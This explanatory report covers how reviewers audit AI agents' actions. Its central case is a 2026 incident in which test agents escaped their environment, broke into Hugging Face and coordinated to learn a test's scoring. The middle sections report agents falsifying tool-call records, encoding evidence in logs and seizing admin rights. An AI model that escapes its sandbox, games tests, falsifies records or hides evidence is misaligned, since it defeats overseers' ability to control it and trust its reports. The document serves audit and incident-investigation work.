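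OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "Lack of Audit and Telemetry" among its ten main risks for the Model Context Protocol. The entry makes sense because the protocol itself requires little logging.

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity center asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a verifiable way, and how to tie each action back to a person's authorization. These are the right questions, and the fact that NIST was still asking them suggests they had no settled answers. NIST has also been adapting its general catalog of security controls to agents. The catalog already has a useful list of what an audit record should contain: what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who was involved. The list doesn't include the rule in force, so the €200 question would remain undecidable. For federal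 systems where a failure would do the most damage, the catalog's standard selection of controls also includes cryptographic protection of audit records. Vendors look for this kind of firm requirement in the AI Act, but this one applies to a small set of US government systems.

### The outside auditors of 2026

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before the scope of the audits is settled. The commitments are voluntary and concern the companies' own controls.

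Auditors of a model company could tell the shop about records it can't inspect itself, such as whether the name `example-model-2026-08` always referred to the same model. They would need access to the company's internal release records and permission to publish what they find. Their audit won't show whether the shop's gateway applied the €200 rule.

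## Can reviewers find out what happened from these records?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The investigations that followed are probably the largest public test so far of whether people can work out from records what agents did. Investigators could reconstruct most of the events, but only by having language models read the records. Hugging Face's own evidence only partly showed who had acted and why.

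### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took from July 9 to July 13. Much of the detail came from the agents' own logs. The company retrieved some of these from the outside machine the agents were using, while it was still fighting off the intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation of how it matched those logs to commands and to its own platform's logs. Because the company retrieved only some of the agents' logs, the true number of actions may be higher.

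The actions were spread unevenly across the intrusion. According to noze's company blog summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on July 11. That is 44% of the 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, and about 320 an hour, roughly twice the average for the whole intrusion.

Reconstructing all this by hand would have been impractical. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the last action, describes how the company ran language-model agents over the whole log. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days, but gives no error rate. Its detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came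 out on July 27, two weeks after the intrusion ended.

The agents had encoded some of the evidence in the logs, so reviewers couldn't read it without decoding it. noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets (such as keys and passwords) that analysts found after working out the encoding. Even then, the company could decipher most, but not all, of the encoded material.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An organization that expects to investigate its agents this way should pick a model and test it on old incidents before it needs one.

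The company's accounts differ somewhat on how well its alarms worked. According to the July 16 disclosure, correlating several warning signals revealed the intrusion. noze's summary of the later timeline says that several security tools raised alerts, but nobody prioritized them highly enough or combined them while the intrusion was under way. Both could be true if the correlation came late. Either way, records good enough to reconstruct an intrusion may do little to stop an agent in time.

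Ordinary records did let Hugging Face rule out some damage. Network logs showed that nobody had copied an internal database in bulk, and the company's published software packages still matched their expected hashes. Customers often care most about having such damage ruled out.

### What the victim's records couldn't show

On July 16, Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI identified the model five days later, according to the dates given by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models. So Hugging Face could list thousands of actions before it knew whose agents had carried them out.

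OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, could read the agents' own transcripts, including their written reasoning. Their picture differs from the one Hugging Face had published a month earlier:

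| Question | Hugging Face's account of July 27 | Wijk and colleagues, August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | "The agent" | About 700 agents, coordinating through a shared message board |
| Why? | To steal the solutions to a test | Mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked |

Hugging Face's guess about the motive was reasonable, because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test. But it is hard to tell from a list of files whether the agents wanted the answers or wanted to know how the answers would be marked. Their reasoning and their messages to one another suggest they wanted to know about the marking. That isn't proof, since models' written reasoning often omits what influenced them, but messages that persuaded hundreds of other agents to join in are better evidence than an explanation written afterward.

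### How complete were the transcripts?

Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

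Like comparing the payment company's refunds with the shop's trail, this method works whenever two records of the same events exist. A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure. For example, if the researchers had found 91 of the 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%.

Other problems were harder to measure:

- **Times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for single actions. The researchers estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.
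- **False entries.** In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the record of some tool calls, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They could not rule out subtler ones, and their search missed some cases they already knew about.
- **A late copy.** OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran it, so they could have edited or deleted messages first. The researchers thought this unlikely to have changed much but could not exclude it.

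The false entries are the most worrying for anyone designing an audit trail. A transcript from the harness is normally much better evidence than an agent's own account, but that advantage disappears if the agent can access the software that produces the transcript.

The choice of transcripts also mattered. On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board. The researchers learned only then that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name. They revised the report substantially after each return visit.

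### Can a language model read the trail?

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, and they concluded that a manual investigation would have been "completely infeasible." They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. One of the three people half-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation," according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

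The analysis agents made several kinds of mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Because one error is an omission and the other a fabrication, asking a model to be more cautious may reduce one while making the other worse.

A third problem was bias in the AI analysis, which Wijk describes as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description, and a model's summary of the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second model review the episode, and its review suggested that the first model might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change.

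Similarly, a customer's false claim of approval that misled the shop's support agent could easily mislead the reviewing model three months later. The reviewing model should therefore get the gateway's approval record separately.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also under suspicion, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model would reduce the risk of a model covering for related models, but it wouldn't eliminate ordinary errors.

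None of this makes model-assisted review a bad idea. The alternative in this case was to leave nearly all the transcripts unread. But the output needs checking, and Wijk and colleagues found that hard because their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. A shop with 10,000 refund conversations could keep the job manageable like this:

1. Ordinary software checks everything that has an exact answer, such as whether an approval came before each refund above €200. The model reads only what needs interpretation, such as whether an email promised money too early.
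2. For each finding, the model must give the record's number and copy the words it relies on. Software confirms that the record exists and contains those words.
3. A person opens the cited records before anyone acts on the finding.
4. A person also reads a random sample of the conversations in which the model found nothing.

The second step catches invented quotations but not bad interpretations of real ones, so a person has to open the record. The fourth step is for missed findings, which have no citation to check. If the model clears 9,900 conversations and a person reads 300 of them without finding a problem, probably fewer than 1% of the cleared conversations have problems. That could still be almost a hundred conversations, so the shop might read more of the cleared ones that involve large refunds.

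### Finding the step where things went wrong

A shop that knows an agent made a bad payment may still not know what to fix. If the harness left the customer's condition about the parcel out of its summary, the mistake happened several steps before the payment. Researchers call the search for that step "failure attribution".

Language models had difficulty finding the cause of a failure from logs in Who&When, an early benchmark. The benchmark, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), contains logs of failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. People marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The models' best results were 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

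Those results are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since. Researchers have also turned to tools built to diagnose coding agents, such as TrajAudit and CodeTracer (both 2026).

Shah and Kathrotia's 2026 result for identifying the step, 98.3%, is far higher than the 14.2% on Who&When, but the tasks differ. Shah and Kathrotia planted their faults, while the Who&When failures arose on their own and people had to judge where each began. Without source links, Shah and Kathrotia's result fell to 48.3%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the records, because even a better model can't follow a link that nobody recorded.

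The right answer can also be unclear. If the summary left out the customer's condition and the gateway then failed to ask for approval, fixing either error would have stopped the refund. If a benchmark counts only the earliest error as correct, a reviewer who names the gateway is scored as wrong, even though the shop needs to fix both.

### LEDGER: from a claim back to its evidence

A reviewer often starts with a statement, such as "The refund was approved and paid," and wants to know what supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that arranges an agent's session for this kind of question. It runs next to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and works in stages:

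1. It copies the session's transcript unchanged and divides it into trace records, such as messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary code does this, and it flags any lines it doesn't recognize.
2. A language model groups related records into "evidence nodes." A command and its output usually form one node, and a file, chart or code change can be a node of its own.
3. The model groups those nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting, carrying out and validating.
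4. It adds labeled links between the nodes.

There are six kinds of link. LEDGER's prototype handles coding sessions, but the shop's refund shows what each would mean:

| Link | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `frames` | A requirement or plan sets the context for something | The €200 rule applies to the refund |
| `uses` | A step takes something as input | The refund call uses the order number |
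| `produces` | A step creates or changes something | The refund call produces the payment company's reply |
| `informs` | A result shapes a later step | The account lookup leads to the refund request |
| `checked_by` | A later step checks a result | The monthly comparison checks the payment |
| `supports` | Evidence justifies a claim | `PAY-88213` supports "The refund was paid" |

The graph may be most useful when it shows that a claim has no supporting evidence. In a correct graph, the support agent's invented claim about the courier's website would have no evidence linked to it. But a language model draws the links, and it may wrongly connect the claim to the account lookup just because both concern the same parcel. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an aid, and let the reviewer open the original records and the log of how LEDGER built the graph.

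The paper gives two worked examples. In one, an agent cleaned a file of hourly air-quality readings and reported the daily pattern. Its first script crashed because an optional piece of software was missing, and the graph connected the crash to the repair, the successful second run and the final chart. In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. In its closing message, the agent reported one passing test run. The graph showed that an earlier run had tested the main behavior and that the agent had later added a separate test for missing points in the network, so a reviewer could see which test covered what.

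These examples show that LEDGER can produce a readable path from a conclusion to its evidence, but not that reviewers reach better verdicts with it. Kim and colleagues report no trial with reviewers, no measure of accuracy or time, and no comparison with a plain log. Both sessions ended well, so neither tests whether the graph would expose a false claim. It is also unclear whether LEDGER would draw the same graph twice from one session, which Kim and colleagues list as a question for further study.

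A fairly small experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could plant errors in 40 sessions, give half the reviewers LEDGER and the other half the transcript, and compare how many errors each group found and how long they took.

### What can be recovered when logs are missing?

Sometimes reviewers have no log. For example, someone may paste a report that several agents worked on into an email without naming the agents or marking which parts each one wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method for working out which agent wrote each part from the text alone.

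The software watermarks the text by using a secret key to tilt the model's choice of each token slightly, in a different way for each agent. A reader wouldn't notice. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for places where the best match changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Its segments overlapped with the true ones by 81–84%, and it did well at recovering the order in which agents followed one another. These are good results for text with no log, although up to 18% of tokens went to the wrong agent.

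Then the researchers stripped all the agents' identifiers as a stress test. Agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. Nian and colleagues call this "non-trivial," but random guessing among four to six equally likely agents would be right 17–25% of the time. The other methods scored well below that, so the test probably used a stricter measure than picking one name from a list. Either way, a method that fails more than three times out of four can give an investigator a lead but can't support an accusation.

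The method also can't identify the author of anything written before it was turned on. It requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which a company that rents its model from another company may not have.

Even with perfect attribution, a reviewer could learn only which agent wrote "Your refund is on its way," not whether money moved or whether anyone approved it. Nian and colleagues state that this kind of recovery can't check a policy or repair a record that someone has altered. A reviewer trying to trace the €340 would learn more from an hour spent asking the payment company for its records.

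### When the reviewer sees more than the public

Readers of an outside review usually can't open the records behind it. OpenAI set the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so others appear as paraphrases. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

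The investigation's scope may matter more than the deletions. Wijk and colleagues mainly studied the week of July 7 to 13, while The Indian Express reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings. The researchers didn't see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

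A second METR review shows that withheld material can change a reviewer's assessment. In October 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who have only the public version can't check whether METR judged those examples fairly.

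Copies outside the companies' control help a little. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 510 files that the agents left in public storage during the Hugging Face intrusion. A security team had copied them automatically. The files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. For part of that time, the team could reconstruct single commands without relying on Hugging Face or OpenAI. A company that wants people to believe its account could provide a similar outside check by depositing hashes of its records with an outside party when an incident begins and letting reviewers publish whether the files they saw match those hashes.

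### Have signed receipts improved an investigation?

No published study seems to have shown that signed receipts made an investigation faster or more accurate. The experiments with agent records test which fields they contain, how models read them, or how long they take to write. The closest practical case is Hugging Face's comparison of its software packages with their expected hashes. It shows that cryptographic checks can help rule out damage, but developers had that technique long before agent receipts existed.

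Receipts might have helped in the July incident. If an outside witness had stored a hash of the message board on July 13, the researchers could have checked whether anyone had changed the earlier messages before OpenAI copied the board a week later, instead of having to judge how likely that was.

Receipts would have helped much less with the falsified tool calls, because the software would have signed the false entries too. Preventing that requires a recorder the agent can't reach, or a second record from the system where the command took effect.
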